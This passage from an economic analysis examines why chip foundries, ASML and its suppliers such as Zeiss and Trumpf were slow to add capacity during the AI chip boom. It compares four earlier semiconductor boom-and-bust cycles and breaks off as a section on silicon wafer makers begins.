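| Evidence | Disbelief | Prudence | Market power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's private demand forecasts | Too low year after year | Right on average | Right on average |
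| Customers guarantee to pay for new capacity | It builds more | It builds more | It builds little more |
| A strong rival expands | It builds no more | It builds no more | It builds more |

Chip makers don't publish their private forecasts, which would be the most useful evidence. Patel says that Nvidia secured most of TSMC's 3nm capacity partly because it signed orders it could not cancel, earlier than Google or Amazon did. He also says that TSMC prefers to give capacity to makers of ordinary processors, whose sales are steadier than those of AI chips. Both claims are consistent with prudence, but they concern how TSMC divides its capacity among customers, and it could have made the same choices without adding capacity.

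TSMC raised its spending in 2026 while Samsung and Intel were trying to win its customers. Demand for AI chips was also rising, so it is unclear whether competition or demand led to the increase. A period when a competitor improved but demand did not rise would be a better test.

Caution best explains TSMC's behaviour in 2026. It spent more as it gathered evidence of demand, and by October it estimated that demand exceeded what it could supply. Its strong position probably meant it had less to lose by being cautious. Doubt about AI demand is a more plausible explanation for the years just after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when TSMC's spending fell slightly two years in a row. Stratechery takes this as a sign that the company "didn't buy the hype".

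### Was the caution reasonable at the time?

In 2023 TSMC had good reasons to hesitate to add capacity. Even in 2025, AI chips brought in less than a fifth of its revenue, so a doubling of AI demand would raise total demand for its wafers by less than a fifth, and TSMC could meet some of that by moving capacity from other products. Based on the table of losses, a foundry whose customers would mostly wait needed to be at least 72% sure of selling an extra unit before building it, and few people outside the AI companies could have been that confident.

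The case for caution was weaker in 2024. An analyst on the January 2026 call said TSMC's shortage of capacity for AI customers began that year, so TSMC no longer needed forecasts to know that those customers wanted more. A fab started then could have been producing chips by 2026 or 2027. But total spending is an imperfect measure of TSMC's response. Patel says that the main bottleneck a few years earlier was packaging, which takes up only a small part of TSMC's budget, so the company could have expanded packaging quickly without spending much more overall.

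If a missing wafer cost customers twice its price in lost profit, an extra unit of capacity was worth building for the supply chain as a whole even if the chance that it would be needed was only about one in nine. TSMC needed much more confidence, because it would have had to pay for the empty fab in the other eight cases, and its ordinary wafer contracts would not have made the cloud companies share that cost.

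## Why do the toolmakers' own suppliers respond last?

A company that makes parts for chip-making machines has most of TSMC's reasons for caution, and some apply to it more strongly. It may have only one or two customers, and facilities that can't be used for anything else. It learns of a boom after cloud companies, chip designers, foundries and toolmakers have each decided to act. Its factories can then take longer to build than a fab.

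### The parts of an EUV machine

EUV light comes from tiny drops of molten tin. A laser heats each drop until it gives off the light. Mirrors carry the light to a mask, which works like a stencil for one layer of the chip, and then to the wafer. Patel divides the machine into the light source, the optics, and the two stages that move the mask and the wafer. A separate supplier provides the laser that drives the light source.

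| Part | What it does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Drive laser | Heats the tin drops | Trumpf, a German laser maker |
| Light source | Produces the drops and the light | Cymer in San Diego, which ASML owns |
| Optics | Carry the light to the mask and the wafer | Zeiss SMT, the chip division of Zeiss |
| Stages | Move the mask and the wafer | Connecticut (mask) and Europe (wafer) |

ASML can't ship a machine without all of these, so the scarcest one limits how many it can ship. That one is the optics, according to ASML's 2025 annual report, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026). Zeiss SMT's capacity limits how many systems ASML can produce, and if Zeiss stopped production for long, ASML "would effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business.

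Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to use mirrors instead of lenses. Zeiss polishes each mirror to a precise curve and coats it with many very thin layers. A small error in the curve or a flaw in one layer can spoil the pattern on the wafer. The published details are for high-NA machines, whose mirrors weigh several hundred kilograms, about ten times as much as those in standard EUV machines. Zeiss spends months shaping them, then checks them in a vacuum chamber that weighs more than 150 tons and has over 100,000 parts.

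ASML needs too few mirrors for mass production. Patel, speaking from memory, said each machine has about 18, so the roughly 65 low-NA machines ASML planned to ship in 2026 would need fewer than 1,200. He also guessed that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on the mirrors. That looks low for a division with €5 billion in yearly sales, but his point that Zeiss can't train new people quickly is plausible. Slow hiring of skilled workers also held back the machine maker in the simulation by Anderson and colleagues.

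A larger building lets Zeiss work on more mirrors at once, but each mirror still takes just as long. If a mirror took nine months and a plant had room for 90, the plant would finish ten a month. A new hall with room for 30 more would raise output to about 13 a month, but not until nine months after the hall opened. If the measuring equipment could test only ten mirrors a month, output would stay at ten until Zeiss built more of it.

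### Zeiss's new buildings

Zeiss makes the optical columns for ASML's machines in Oberkochen and Wetzlar, Germany, and is expanding in both towns. At Oberkochen it is adding about 25,000 square metres for production and related work. It broke ground there in May 2022 and moved into the first building in July 2026, but that building contains offices, according to ZEISS (2026). The other buildings will open one by one.

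The Wetzlar factory has also taken years. ZEISS announced it in October 2022, saying that customer demand required more capacity (ZEISS, 2022). According to ZEISS, construction began in March 2023 on a project that includes 150 new jobs and a building of more than 12,000 square metres, with low-vibration areas for optics, coating and assembly. The company celebrated the topping-out in June 2024 (ZEISS, 2024) and was still building in July 2026, 45 months after the announcement. The two expansions total less than 40,000 square metres, about the size of the cleanroom in one large fab.

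Zeiss committed to both projects before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the halls that will make mirrors for the AI boom are a response to the previous chip boom. Patel therefore goes too far when he says Zeiss has not tried to expand, but his complaint about scale is more convincing. He thinks suppliers are preparing for ASML to make about 100 EUV machines a year, when AI developers' plans would require a couple of hundred.

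Zeiss SMT increased its sales by 23% to €5.06 billion in the year to September 2025, without waiting for the new halls. ASML's purchases from Zeiss SMT grew from €3.33 billion in 2023 to €4.41 billion in 2025, although some of the increase may reflect higher prices and costlier high-NA optics.

In August 2026 the head of Zeiss SMT, Frank Rohmund, was confident that the company could meet demand and said it could expand further if necessary, according to Nieuws.nl's *Zeiss kan vraag aan* (2026). Two months later ASML expected shortages of its machines in 2027 and 2028, according to Euronews' *ASML meldet Rekordumsatz von 11,7 Mrd. € und warnt vor Engpässen* (2026). Both could be right, because Zeiss may be able to supply everything ASML has asked for while ASML asks for less than it would need to meet chip makers' demand.

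ASML itself can grow more easily. It plans to raise output without new cleanrooms, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). It is cutting the time it takes to build a machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, so the same cleanrooms could produce roughly 40% more machines a year. ASML would also need more optics to do this, so it presumably expects Zeiss to deliver them.

### Lasers, light sources and stages

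Trumpf would be almost as hard to replace as Zeiss. The company told Kuo (2026), in *Trumpf builds EUV moat with 40 years of chip tech*, that its EUV laser took more than 40 years of research and over 20 years of work with ASML. In July 2026, Trumpf reported that its EUV business with ASML had grown noticeably because of demand for chips.

However, Trumpf earns most of its money from machine tools and other industrial lasers, and those markets had been weak. Its orders fell for three years and its revenue for two before it recovered in the year to June 2026, according to bbr.news' *Trumpf Is Growing Again Thanks to the U.S. Market*. Optics & Photonics News' *Trumpf Sees Signs of Recovery* (2026) described the company as moving from managing decline to preparing for cautious expansion. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Trumpf macht wieder Gewinn* (2026) reported that it was back in profit by October.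 A sub-supplier can therefore have little money to expand during a chip boom because its other customers are in a slump. There is no sign, though, that lasers have held up ASML's deliveries.

ASML doesn't have to persuade Cymer to expand, because it can decide on the capacity for making light sources along with its own. Even without producing more sources, Cymer can help by making them more powerful. Patel expects their power to rise from 500 watts to 1,000. A brighter source prints each layer faster, so each machine can process more wafers.

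The stages have the difficult job of moving heavy objects quickly and stopping them in exactly the right place. According to Patel, the mask stage accelerates at about nine times the force of gravity, and the mask and wafer move in opposite directions as the machine prints. Each movement has to be accurate to less than a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) because the errors add up.

These suppliers have suppliers of their own. Patel says more than 10,000 companies contribute to ASML's machines, directly or through other suppliers. Zeiss SMT has bought lens-making machines from two specialists, Satisloh and OptoTech, in orders worth several million euros, according to Evertiq. Hundreds of billions of dollars in data-centre spending may reach companies like these as an order for a few polishing machines.

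### Valves, power supplies and parts that wear out

Etching and thin-film machines depend on a different set of specialist suppliers. The machines process wafers in a vacuum chamber whose valves must open and close constantly without shedding dust. Radio-frequency power supplies turn the gas inside into plasma, an electrically charged gas that etches the wafer or helps form a film on it. The plasma also eats away at the ceramic and silicon parts around the wafer, so fabs have to keep replacing them.

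In a boom, makers of these replaceable parts get more orders from both toolmakers and fabs. Suppose a company sells 100 silicon rings a month, 70 as spares and 30 for new machines. Toolmakers then double their output, and fabs go from 85% of capacity to full capacity. Orders for new machines rise to 60 rings and orders for spares to about 82, so the company needs to make 42% more. A company that made valves only for new machines would have to double its output. Demand for spares makes the swings in total orders smaller, but it also leaves toolmakers competing with fabs for the same parts.

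Slow deliveries of spare parts delayed the industry in the last big shortage. In 2021 the materials research firm TECHCET found that lead times for parts that wear out had reached a record, rising 50% to 100% in most cases, according to Semiconductor Digest. Some ceramic and silicon parts took more than nine months to arrive instead of one or two.

### Did missing parts cause the long waits of 2026?

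Some parts took as long as 40 months to arrive, according to 권, which suggests that parts shortages caused the long waits for machines. This explanation is well supported for EUV machines, because ASML itself says that Zeiss limits how many it can build.

The case is weaker for other machines. The slowest of them took around two years to arrive, and a machine can't ship until it has all its parts. So toolmakers must have stocked the parts with 40-month lead times or ordered them long in advance, or very few machines needed them. A part ordered in mid-2026 with a 40-month lead time would arrive in late 2029, so the worst effects may not have appeared yet.

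Barbarini wrote in DQIndia that lead times for components had "broadly improved", although they were becoming less predictable for some specialised parts used in AI and electric cars. Her article gives 2025 investment as an estimate, so she probably wrote it around the start of 2026. If she was right, most of the parts shortage developed during 2026, alongside the surge in machine orders. That surge would have lengthened the queues at both toolmakers and parts makers, even if neither was delaying the other.

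Parts shortages probably made the delays worse, but toolmakers' own limits appear to have mattered too. ETNews reported that even toolmakers that had expanded early had no spare capacity. If parts had been the only problem, they would have had idle assembly halls and half-finished machines.

### Thin margins and plant with one use

ASML bought €4.41 billion of goods from Zeiss SMT in 2025, around 85% of the division's sales after a rough adjustment for their different financial years. If ASML stopped ordering, Zeiss would have little other use for its EUV plant, whereas a foundry with an empty fab can at least look for another chip designer.

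Some sub-suppliers also earn much less on each sale than their customers do. Trumpf's operating profit fell from €501 million to €59 million in the year to June 2025, according to Machinery Market's *Global economic slowdown impacts Trumpf's results* (2025). Its profit was 1.4% of its €4.3 billion in sales, down from almost 10% a year earlier. ASML's net profit in the third quarter of 2026 was €4.96 billion, or 43% of its €11.66 billion in sales, according to trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026). Trumpf's figures cover the whole company, though, and its EUV lasers may be much more profitable.

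The newsvendor rule shows why margins matter. Suppose a parts maker earns €10 on a part that sells for €100. Of the other €90, it spends €60 on materials, which it can save if the order doesn't come, and €30 on plant, which it can't. Missing a sale costs it €10 and an unused unit of capacity costs it €30, so the ratio is 10/(10 + 30), or 0.25. If it expects demand of 100 units with a standard deviation of 20, it should build capacity for 87. The same calculation gave 108 for TSMC.

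Poor information makes this worse. If the parts maker is so far from the final buyer that the standard deviation of its demand forecast is 40 units, it should build for only 73. A company with TSMC's margins, facing the same uncertainty, would build for 116. Better forecasts would therefore encourage expansion most among companies with thin margins.

TECHCET reported in 2021 that materials makers had been reluctant to expand for 15 to 20 years because chip demand had slumped every three to five years. Some of them had invested just before a downturn, then had to run at a loss or close. TECHCET's president, Lita Shon-Roy, said the industry rarely had more than two strong years in a row, and she expected a correction in late 2023 or early 2024.

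The downturn came roughly on schedule, with memory makers losing money in 2023, so suppliers that had held back in 2021 had reason to think they were right. Their rule of thumb looked less useful by October 2026, when ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, saw no end to the growth and said some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030. But suppliers that have been through four slumps may want more than a toolmaker's optimism before they add capacity.

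### The hold-up problem

A supplier may have another reason not to build, even if it is sure demand will last. Once it has paid for capacity that only one customer can use, that customer can demand a lower price. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Suppose a plant costs €100 million and can make 1,000 parts over its life, with wages and materials of €50,000 per part. Each part costs €150,000 in total. A toolmaker promises to pay €180,000 per part, which would give the supplier a total profit of €30 million. After the supplier has built the plant, the toolmaker offers only €100,000. The supplier can't get its €100 million back, and any price above €50,000 is better than leaving the plant idle, so it accepts and loses €50 million overall.

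A supplier that expects the toolmaker to push the price down once the plant is built will not build it, so the toolmaker never gets parts for which it would have paid €180,000. The supplier risks less if the plant can also serve other customers. If another customer would pay €140,000 for the parts, the toolmaker can't push the price below that, and the supplier loses at most €10 million.

The supplier can also put pressure on the toolmaker. ASML has nowhere else to buy EUV optics, and a new source is unlikely to appear soon. In *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과"*, Kwon (2026) reports that Rohmund called 15 years a "reasonable estimate" for China to develop its own EUV machines. Rohmund opposes tighter export controls, so he has an interest in the question, but ASML could not replace Zeiss quickly even on a much shorter estimate. If ASML tried to force a ruinous price on Zeiss, it would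 risk its own deliveries.

The hold-up problem is probably more serious for makers of ordinary parts than for Zeiss, because their customers can switch to competitors. Barbarini says that qualifying an alternative supplier usually takes six to 18 months. A valve maker's customer would find it hard to leave during that time, but the valve maker's new plant may need many more years to pay for itself.

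ASML, which owns a minority stake in Zeiss SMT, has also helped finance Zeiss's expansion. At the end of 2025 it had €1.91 billion in outstanding loans to the division and had paid €1.19 billion in advance for optics. It agreed to the first of two €1 billion loan facilities in September 2021, eight months before Zeiss broke ground at Oberkochen. Since May 2025 its loans for new plant have been interest-free, with repayments that vary with Zeiss SMT's revenue. ASML would therefore be repaid more slowly if it cut its orders or forced down the price of optics.

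These terms would reduce the fear of hold-up, but also the fear of an idle factory, and the loans may simply have been a cheap way to raise money. We can't tell from the terms which problem ASML was trying to solve, but they suggest that a promise to buy was not enough to get the optics plants built as fast as ASML wanted.

### How far companies can see along the chain

Sub-suppliers know little about final demand, and their customers' customers often know little about them. *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* (Hur and Samtani, 2026) cites a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which most companies understood their supply risks only as far as their direct suppliers. The survey covered what buyers know about suppliers, not how well a mirror maker can see demand for AI, but it helps explain why warnings come late. A cloud company that doesn't know its chips depend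 on a coating hall in Wetzlar has no reason to tell Zeiss about its plans.

Hur and Samtani also tested whether information about a company's partners helps predict its results. They trained a model on a network of 15,186 companies, then used it to forecast quarterly changes at 116 semiconductor firms from late 2023 to the end of 2024. The model's average error in revenue one quarter ahead was $174 million, compared with $228 million for the best model that treated each company separately.

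Some of the improvement may have come from other data in the model, such as trade figures and natural disasters. A simpler model that treated suppliers and customers the same way had an average error of $246 million, which was worse than ignoring them. Each model was run only once, but the results suggest that a company's partners can provide early signs of change if the company knows how to interpret them.

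ASML could see demand more clearly in 2026. Long-term agreements with their own customers gave chip makers "quite unprecedented visibility" of the market and encouraged them to commit to buying machines, according to ASML (2026). ASML could pass this information directly to Zeiss because it is the only large customer for Zeiss's EUV optics.

Even orders for 2029 and 2030 may not give Zeiss enough notice to build another factory. If it had announced one in October 2026 and built it at the same pace as the Wetzlar plant, construction would still be under way in July 2030. Zeiss could perhaps build faster, but after construction it would have to equip the factory, train its staff and spend months making the first mirrors.

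## How did the delay play out in earlier chip cycles?

Four earlier chip cycles are recent enough to compare with the AI boom: the memory boom of the mid-1990s, the internet boom, the memory race that ended in the financial crisis, and the pandemic shortage. In each, a lot of new capacity started up after demand had stopped growing.

Most of the figures below are worldwide yearly totals. Chip sales figures come from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip makers' trade group, which uses data collected by World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS). Most machine sales figures come from SEMI. Machines account for most of a fab's cost, so their sales are a rough measure of spending on fabs. Machine sales lag behind orders because a toolmaker records a sale only when it delivers. After a surge of orders, sales can keep rising for a year or two while new orders fall.

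### The memory boom of 1995

Personal computers drove the first of these booms. Chip sales rose by about 42% in 1995, the year Microsoft released Windows 95, and memory makers in Korea, Japan and Taiwan were building fabs to meet demand. Some analysts already questioned whether PCs could absorb all the new memory capacity. In March 1995, the market-research firm Dataquest held a telephone briefing on the question, advertised as *1995-1996 DRAM Fab Outlook* (1995).

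Memory prices had fallen 80% by October 1996, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Memory-Chip Prices Rebound a Little Bit After 80 Percent Drop* (1996). Micron's profit fell 30% in the year to August. Total chip sales fell about 9% in 1996, almost entirely because of memory. *Prior cycles*, an anonymous set of notes that credits the 9% figure to Dataquest, attributes the fall to an overestimate of the demand Windows 95 would create, which coincided with new Asian fabs and better yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work).

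Machine sales took much longer to fall. In Asia outside Japan, they grew from $0.8 billion in 1990 to $8.6 billion in 1997, according to Semiconductor Digest, and were still growing a year after memory prices collapsed. They fell only in 1998, by about 20%, when the Asian financial crisis struck. A company that stops building a fab halfway loses most of what it has spent, so it may finish the fab even in a glut. Taiwanese newcomers also wanted a place in the market.

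The surplus lasted for years. In January 1998, Dataquest's *DRAM Supply/Demand Quarterly Statistics* found that memory capacity still clearly exceeded demand. It forecast that the two would balance by the end of the year, but only if memory makers held back their spending. Taiwanese companies had another generation of fabs due to affect the market in 1999. Korean and Japanese makers had moved production from 16-megabit to 64-megabit chips, but 64-megabit chips were already in surplus too, though less so than 16-megabit chips.

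Some of the extra supply needed no new fab. Micron was especially good at redesigning memory chips to be smaller, which let it cut more of them from each wafer. If a redesign reduces a chip's area by 20%, the same wafers yield 25% more chips, so a company can add to a glut even after freezing its spending.

In June 1998, the SIA forecast that chip sales would fall 1.8% that year, to $134.6 billion (RF Globalnet, *Global Semiconductor Sales to Decline 1.8% in 1998*, 1998), but they fell by about 8%.

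### The internet crash of 2001

Chip sales recovered in 1999 and rose another 37% in 2000, to about $204 billion, as companies bought computers and network equipment for the internet. Toolmakers had their fastest growth on record up to then. Their sales reached $47.7 billion, according to Semiconductor Digest (2002).

Chip sales in 2001 were almost a third lower than in 2000. They fell by double-digit percentages in each of the first three quarters, then levelled off at $30.5 billion a quarter, according to Vision Systems Design's *SIA reports $139 billion in sales for 2001 global chip market* (2002).

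This time, machine sales fell almost at once, from $12.98 billion in the third quarter of 2000 to $7.07 billion in the second quarter of 2001 and $5.63 billion in the third, according to Vision Systems Design's *Worldwide semiconductor-equipment market dives 55.6%* (2001). Orders fell further than sales, and in the last quarter of 2001 they were 67% lower than a year earlier, according to Electronics Online's *Chip equipment sales fall*. The cancelled soft orders that Terwiesch and colleagues recorded were probably part of that drop, since their data run to July 2001.

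Toolmakers also waited longer than chip makers for the recovery. Chip sales stopped falling at the end of 2001 and were about flat in 2002. But machine sales fell another 30% in 2002, to $18.5 billion, according to an estimate by the analyst firm Gartner reported in *Chip Making Equipment Sales Slide* (Singer, 2003). North American toolmakers' monthly sales did not rise above their year-earlier level until September 2002, and then by only 2.5%, according to *Semiconductor-equipment book-to-bill ratio plunges* (Vision Systems Design, 2002).

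Idle fabs explain most of this. On the schedule worked out earlier, a new fab ships its first chips 14 months after its machines arrive. The first chips from a machine delivered in the record third quarter of 2000 would therefore have shipped in the last quarter of 2001, when chip sales were at their lowest. Chip sales did not pass their 2000 level until 2004, when they reached $213 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Global semiconductor sales hit record $213 billion*. Until then, chip makers as a group had little need for more machines except to replace old ones or make newer kinds of chip.

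In the 2001 slump, machine sales fell 65% in Taiwan but only 17% in Japan. Taiwan's chip industry consisted largely of foundries, which tend to gain the most orders in a boom and lose the most in a slump because chip makers that use both foundries and their own fabs usually fill their own first. Taiwan's fabs had also bought more machines than Japan's in 2000, so they had more to cut.

### The memory race and the financial crisis

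The 2008 financial crisis deepened this slump, but the memory industry was already in trouble. *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle* (Lee, 2015) traces the trouble to a DRAM shortage in 2006. PC makers had forecast too little demand, partly because they underestimated sales in China, and so misled the memory makers. Samsung had also converted some DRAM lines to flash memory after DRAM prices plunged in September 2005. It had a secret long-term deal to supply Apple, which needed large quantities of flash for the iPod Nano.

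High profits in 2006 led the memory makers to expand, and most of them kept expanding in 2007 while their losses grew. Lee attributes this to how they compete. One company's DRAM is much like another's, so the company that can make it most cheaply survives. Larger fabs and newer machines lower the cost. A company that stopped investing would have fallen behind its rivals and might not have lasted until the recovery, so each had a reason to continue even though together they were building too much. Newspapers called this a "chicken game", after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

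Forecasters largely failed to predict the DRAM crash of 2008. Two well-known analysts had expected chip sales to grow by 7% and 12% in 2007, according to Chip History Center's *The DRAM crash of 2008*. In January 2008, another expected DRAM revenue to rise slightly that year. Instead, prices fell below the cost of the materials, and DRAM makers lost $8 billion in nine months. Two of them, Qimonda and Elpida, eventually left the industry.

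*Semiconductor industry in trouble as recession worsens* (Barak, 2009) reports that machine sales fell 31% in 2008, to $29.52 billion. Taiwanese purchases fell by more than half, mainly because memory makers cut back. Total machine sales fell to $15.92 billion in 2009, 63% lower than in 2007, while chip sales fell only about 11% over the same two years.

In the 2010 rebound, chip sales rose about 32% and machine sales rose 148%, to $39.54 billion, a record increase according to SEMI (2011). Much of the rise in machine sales was a return to normal, since they were still lower than in 2007. In 2009, chip makers had spent only about $7 on machines for every $100 of chip sales, compared with $17 in 2007. That drop was so large that they had probably put off replacing worn-out machines as well as cancelling expansions, and in 2010 they may have had to replace machines and expand at the same time.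 Weak chip demand wasn't the only cause of the drop, because banks had also stopped lending to many companies during the crisis.

Many of the machines bought in 2010 would have been running by 2011, when chip sales stopped growing. Chip sales stayed at around $300 billion a year from 2010 to 2013. Machine sales peaked at about $43 billion in 2011, then fell 15% in 2012 (SEMI, 2013) and another 14% in 2013, to $31.58 billion (SEMI, 2014). This is the clearest case of the acceleration principle in the four cycles. Machine sales fell by more than a quarter because chip demand levelled off, without a crash in chip sales or a financial crisis centred on the chip industry.

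### The pandemic shortage and the glut that followed

Chip makers entered the pandemic after a slump in memory. I-Connect007's *DRAM Capex to Plunge 28% in 2019 After Huge Outlays in 2017-18* reported a forecast that DRAM makers would cut capital spending by 28% in 2019. Sales of chip-making machines fell 7% that year, to $59.8 billion, according to SEMI (2020).

Then people bought laptops and other electronics to work and study at home. Chip sales in September 2020 were 12% higher than a year earlier, the second straight month of double-digit growth, according to SEMI (2020). Machine sales were already growing faster than chip sales, so they did not lag behind this boom. Chip makers had probably planned these purchases before the pandemic, because machines delivered in September 2020 had usually been ordered several months earlier.

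Demand rose further in 2021, when chip sales increased by about 26%. Some of that demand was real, and some was the "tactical demand" from frightened buyers that Ulrich and colleagues described. Machine sales reached $102.6 billion that year, 72% more than in 2019, and set another record of $107.6 billion in 2022, according to SEMI (2023).

By the first quarter of 2023 there was a glut, with 31 weeks of memory in stock, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*. Chip sales fell by about 8% that year. Machine sales barely fell, to $106.3 billion, according to SEMI. Purchases dropped 27% in Taiwan, but American subsidies helped raise them by 15% in North America, and Chinese fabs also bought many more machines. Machine makers still had to deliver a large backlog of orders from the shortage.

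The result was a lot of unused capacity. Hutcheson (2024) wrote in *ASML's Miss* that chip makers' utilisation had crashed in 2023, while machine purchases had reached their highest level in 20 years relative to chip sales. Hutcheson estimated that the industry's peak capacity plus what it had already planned could meet the demand expected in 2029. That forecast gave chip makers a good reason to delay new fabs in October 2024, but demand for AI chips made it obsolete within two years.

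### ASML's shortfall and the plan of 2022

ASML was one of the main bottlenecks during the pandemic. At the peak of the boom, it could meet only about half the demand for its machines, according to van Gerven. In the spring of 2022, its chief executive, Peter Wennink, estimated that it could ship 60% of the DUV machines customers wanted that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML* (2022). The article added that the usual lead time for an order hardly mattered, because ASML first had to build the capacity to make the machine.

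Wennink expected the shortage to last through 2023 and 2024. He told the Financial Times that ASML had to increase its capacity by "significantly more than 50%" (DutchNews.nl, 2022). In November, ASML (2022) announced that it planned to have capacity for 90 standard EUV machines and 600 DUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, and to add capacity for 20 high-NA machines by 2027 or 2028. It had been working towards the same numbers since at least April.

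ASML's *Q2 2022 financial results* (2022), published in July 2022, reported record quarterly orders of €8.5 billion but noted that some customers were already seeing demand for consumer products slow. ASML expected demand from car makers, data centres and the energy industry to make up for the slowdown.

The table uses figures from ASML (2025). System sales include new machines but not service or upgrades. Capital spending is what ASML spent on its own buildings, equipment and similar assets.

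| Year | New orders | System sales | Lithography machines sold | ASML's capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €11.3 billion | €10.3 billion | 258 | €1.0 billion |
| 2021 | €26.2 billion | €13.7 billion | 309 | €0.9 billion |
| 2022 | €30.7 billion | €15.4 billion | 345 | €1.3 billion |
| 2023 | €20.0 billion | €21.9 billion | 449 | €2.2 billion |
| 2024 | €18.9 billion | €21.8 billion | 418 | €2.1 billion |

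In both 2021 and 2022, ASML's orders were worth about twice its sales, which fits van Gerven's estimate that it could meet half of demand. Its backlog grew by almost €28 billion over the two years. At its 2022 delivery rate, ASML would have needed about 22 months to clear that increase alone.

These figures show the three delays. Orders more than doubled in 2021, but ASML's capital spending did not rise until 2022 and peaked in 2023, when new orders had already fallen by a third. Its output also peaked in 2023, during the chip glut. The full capacity in the November plan was due four or five years after orders surged. ASML could raise output by 30% in 2023 without waiting for that capacity, partly because it had found faster ways to build and deliver machines.

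ASML seems to have sized its plan to demand at the peak of the boom. It sold 345 machines in 2022, so if that met half of demand, customers wanted about 690 that year. The planned 90 EUV and 600 DUV machines also add up to 690. But customers who can't get a machine one year still want it the next, so demand during a shortage can overstate how many machines they need each year. Suppose customers need 450 machines a year and ASML makes 345. After two years they are 210 machines short, so they want 660 in the third year. Once they have caught up, they need only 450 a year again.

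By 2024, ASML needed well under two thirds of the planned capacity:

| Type of machine | Yearly capacity planned for 2025 or 2026 | Sold in 2024 | Share of planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 90 | 44 | 49% |
| DUV | 600 | 374 | 62% |

The share for EUV is slightly too high, because the 44 machines included a few high-NA ones, which the plan counted separately. ASML had the capacity to make more machines, since it had sold 31 more in 2023, but customers were postponing fabs. In the third quarter of 2024, ASML received only €2.6 billion in orders, and its share price fell 16% in a day when it published the figure, according to Hutcheson.

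Chinese demand largely offset a fall in ASML's sales elsewhere in 2024. China's share of the company's system sales rose from 29% in 2023 to 41% in 2024. Total system sales hardly changed, so sales to the rest of the world fell by about 18%.

ASML did not have to use all of the planned capacity at once. Van Gerven describes the plan as an expansion that the company could activate when needed, and ASML began to do so in 2026. The company also had a reason to prefer too much capacity to too little. Fouquet told shareholders in 2026 that late deliveries had previously led customers to look for alternatives, Sterling and Vifflin reported for Reuters.

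### The four cycles compared

The table compares the four cycles. When worldwide machine sales for the 1990s are not comparable with later figures, it uses sales in Asia outside Japan, where many of the new memory fabs were.

| | 1995–1998 | 1999–2002 | 2006–2010 | 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What raised demand | PCs | Internet equipment and PCs | PCs and music players, then recovery from the crisis | Work and study at home, then stockpiling |
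| Rise in chip sales | 42% (1995) | 37% (2000) | 32% (2010) | 35% (2019 to 2021) |
| Rise in machine sales | Tenfold in seven years (Asia outside Japan) | Fastest on record until then (2000) | 148% (2010) | 72% (2019 to 2021) |
| Chip sales began to fall | 1996 | Early 2001 | 2008 | Second half of 2022 |
| Machine sales began to fall | 1998 (Asia outside Japan) | First half of 2001 | 2008 | 2023 |
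| Fall in chip sales | 9% (1996) | 32% (2001) | 11% (2007 to 2009) | 8% (2023) |
| Fall in machine sales | 20% (1998, Asia outside Japan) | About 60% (2000 to 2002) | 63% (2007 to 2009) | 1% (2023) |
| Much of the new capacity arrived | 1996 and 1997 | 2001 | 2007, then 2011 | 2022 and 2023 |
| Demand by then | Too low for the new memory fabs | Down by almost a third | Memory glut in 2007, flat chip sales in 2011 | Memory glut |

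The arrival dates are approximate because chip makers rarely announce when a fab reaches full output. The dates for 2001 and 2011 are based on the assumption that machines started producing chips about a year after delivery.

### Was the delay about the same each time?

Surpluses came between about one year and about two and a half years after a boom began. The DRAM shortage began in early 2006, and memory makers were losing money by 2007. During the pandemic, chip sales began rising sharply in the summer of 2020, and the glut began around the start of 2023.

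Memory makers could raise output quickly in 2006 without starting a new fab. They could equip space in existing buildings, switch lines back from flash to DRAM, and make each chip smaller. Toolmakers could probably deliver quickly too. In 2021 they could not, and by 2022 their lead times had grown about sixfold. The building delay is therefore longest in the biggest booms, when toolmakers also run out of capacity.

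These intervals measure the delay only roughly, because a surplus can come from falling demand as well as from new supply. In 2001, demand fell so far that there would have been a surplus even if no new fab had opened. In 1996 and 2007, prices collapsed mainly because memory makers had added too much capacity. The pandemic glut came from both new supply and falling demand, as people who had bought a laptop in 2020 did not need another in 2022.

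The delay was also longer further up the chain. ASML's orders jumped in 2021 and its output peaked in 2023. The larger capacity it planned in response was due in 2025 or 2026. In July 2026, Zeiss was still working on construction projects it had begun before the glut.

Cutting back was sometimes much faster than expanding. In 2001, machine orders collapsed within a year of the peak in chip sales. A chip maker can cancel an order in a day, while a new fab takes at least a year or two. Memory makers took longer to cut back in 1996 and 2007 because they were competing for market share. After 2022, large backlogs and Chinese purchases kept machine makers busy.

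### Did machine orders always swing more than chip sales?

Machine sales swung more than chip sales in most cases where the figures allow a comparison. They fell about twice as far as chip sales in the internet crash and almost six times as far in the financial crisis. They rose about twice as fast in the pandemic and more than four times as fast in 2010. In 2023, however, chip sales fell 8% and machine sales only 1%.

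That exception arises partly because the figures count sales rather than orders. ASML's orders fell 35% in 2023, while its system sales rose 42% as it worked through its backlog. Its orders swung far more than chip sales, as the acceleration principle predicts. But ASML is only one toolmaker, and its orders are unusually uneven because each EUV machine is so expensive.

A backlog can therefore protect a toolmaker from a slump that is shorter than the backlog. A toolmaker with two years of orders waiting can keep its factory busy through a year without new orders, provided that customers don't cancel. Customers did cancel in 2001, so a backlog may offer less protection than its size suggests.

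The ratio between the two swings is also less precise than it seems, because chip sales are measured in money. When memory prices fall 80%, chip revenue can drop even if fabs make more chips than the year before. Wafer output usually swings less than chip revenue, so machine sales probably swung more relative to wafer output than the table suggests.

### Silicon wafers, the slow case

Makers of blank silicon wafers went through a single cycle that lasted about 15 years. In the mid-2000s, they expanded to supply fabs that were switching to wafers 30 centimetres across. The financial crisis then left them with too much capacity.

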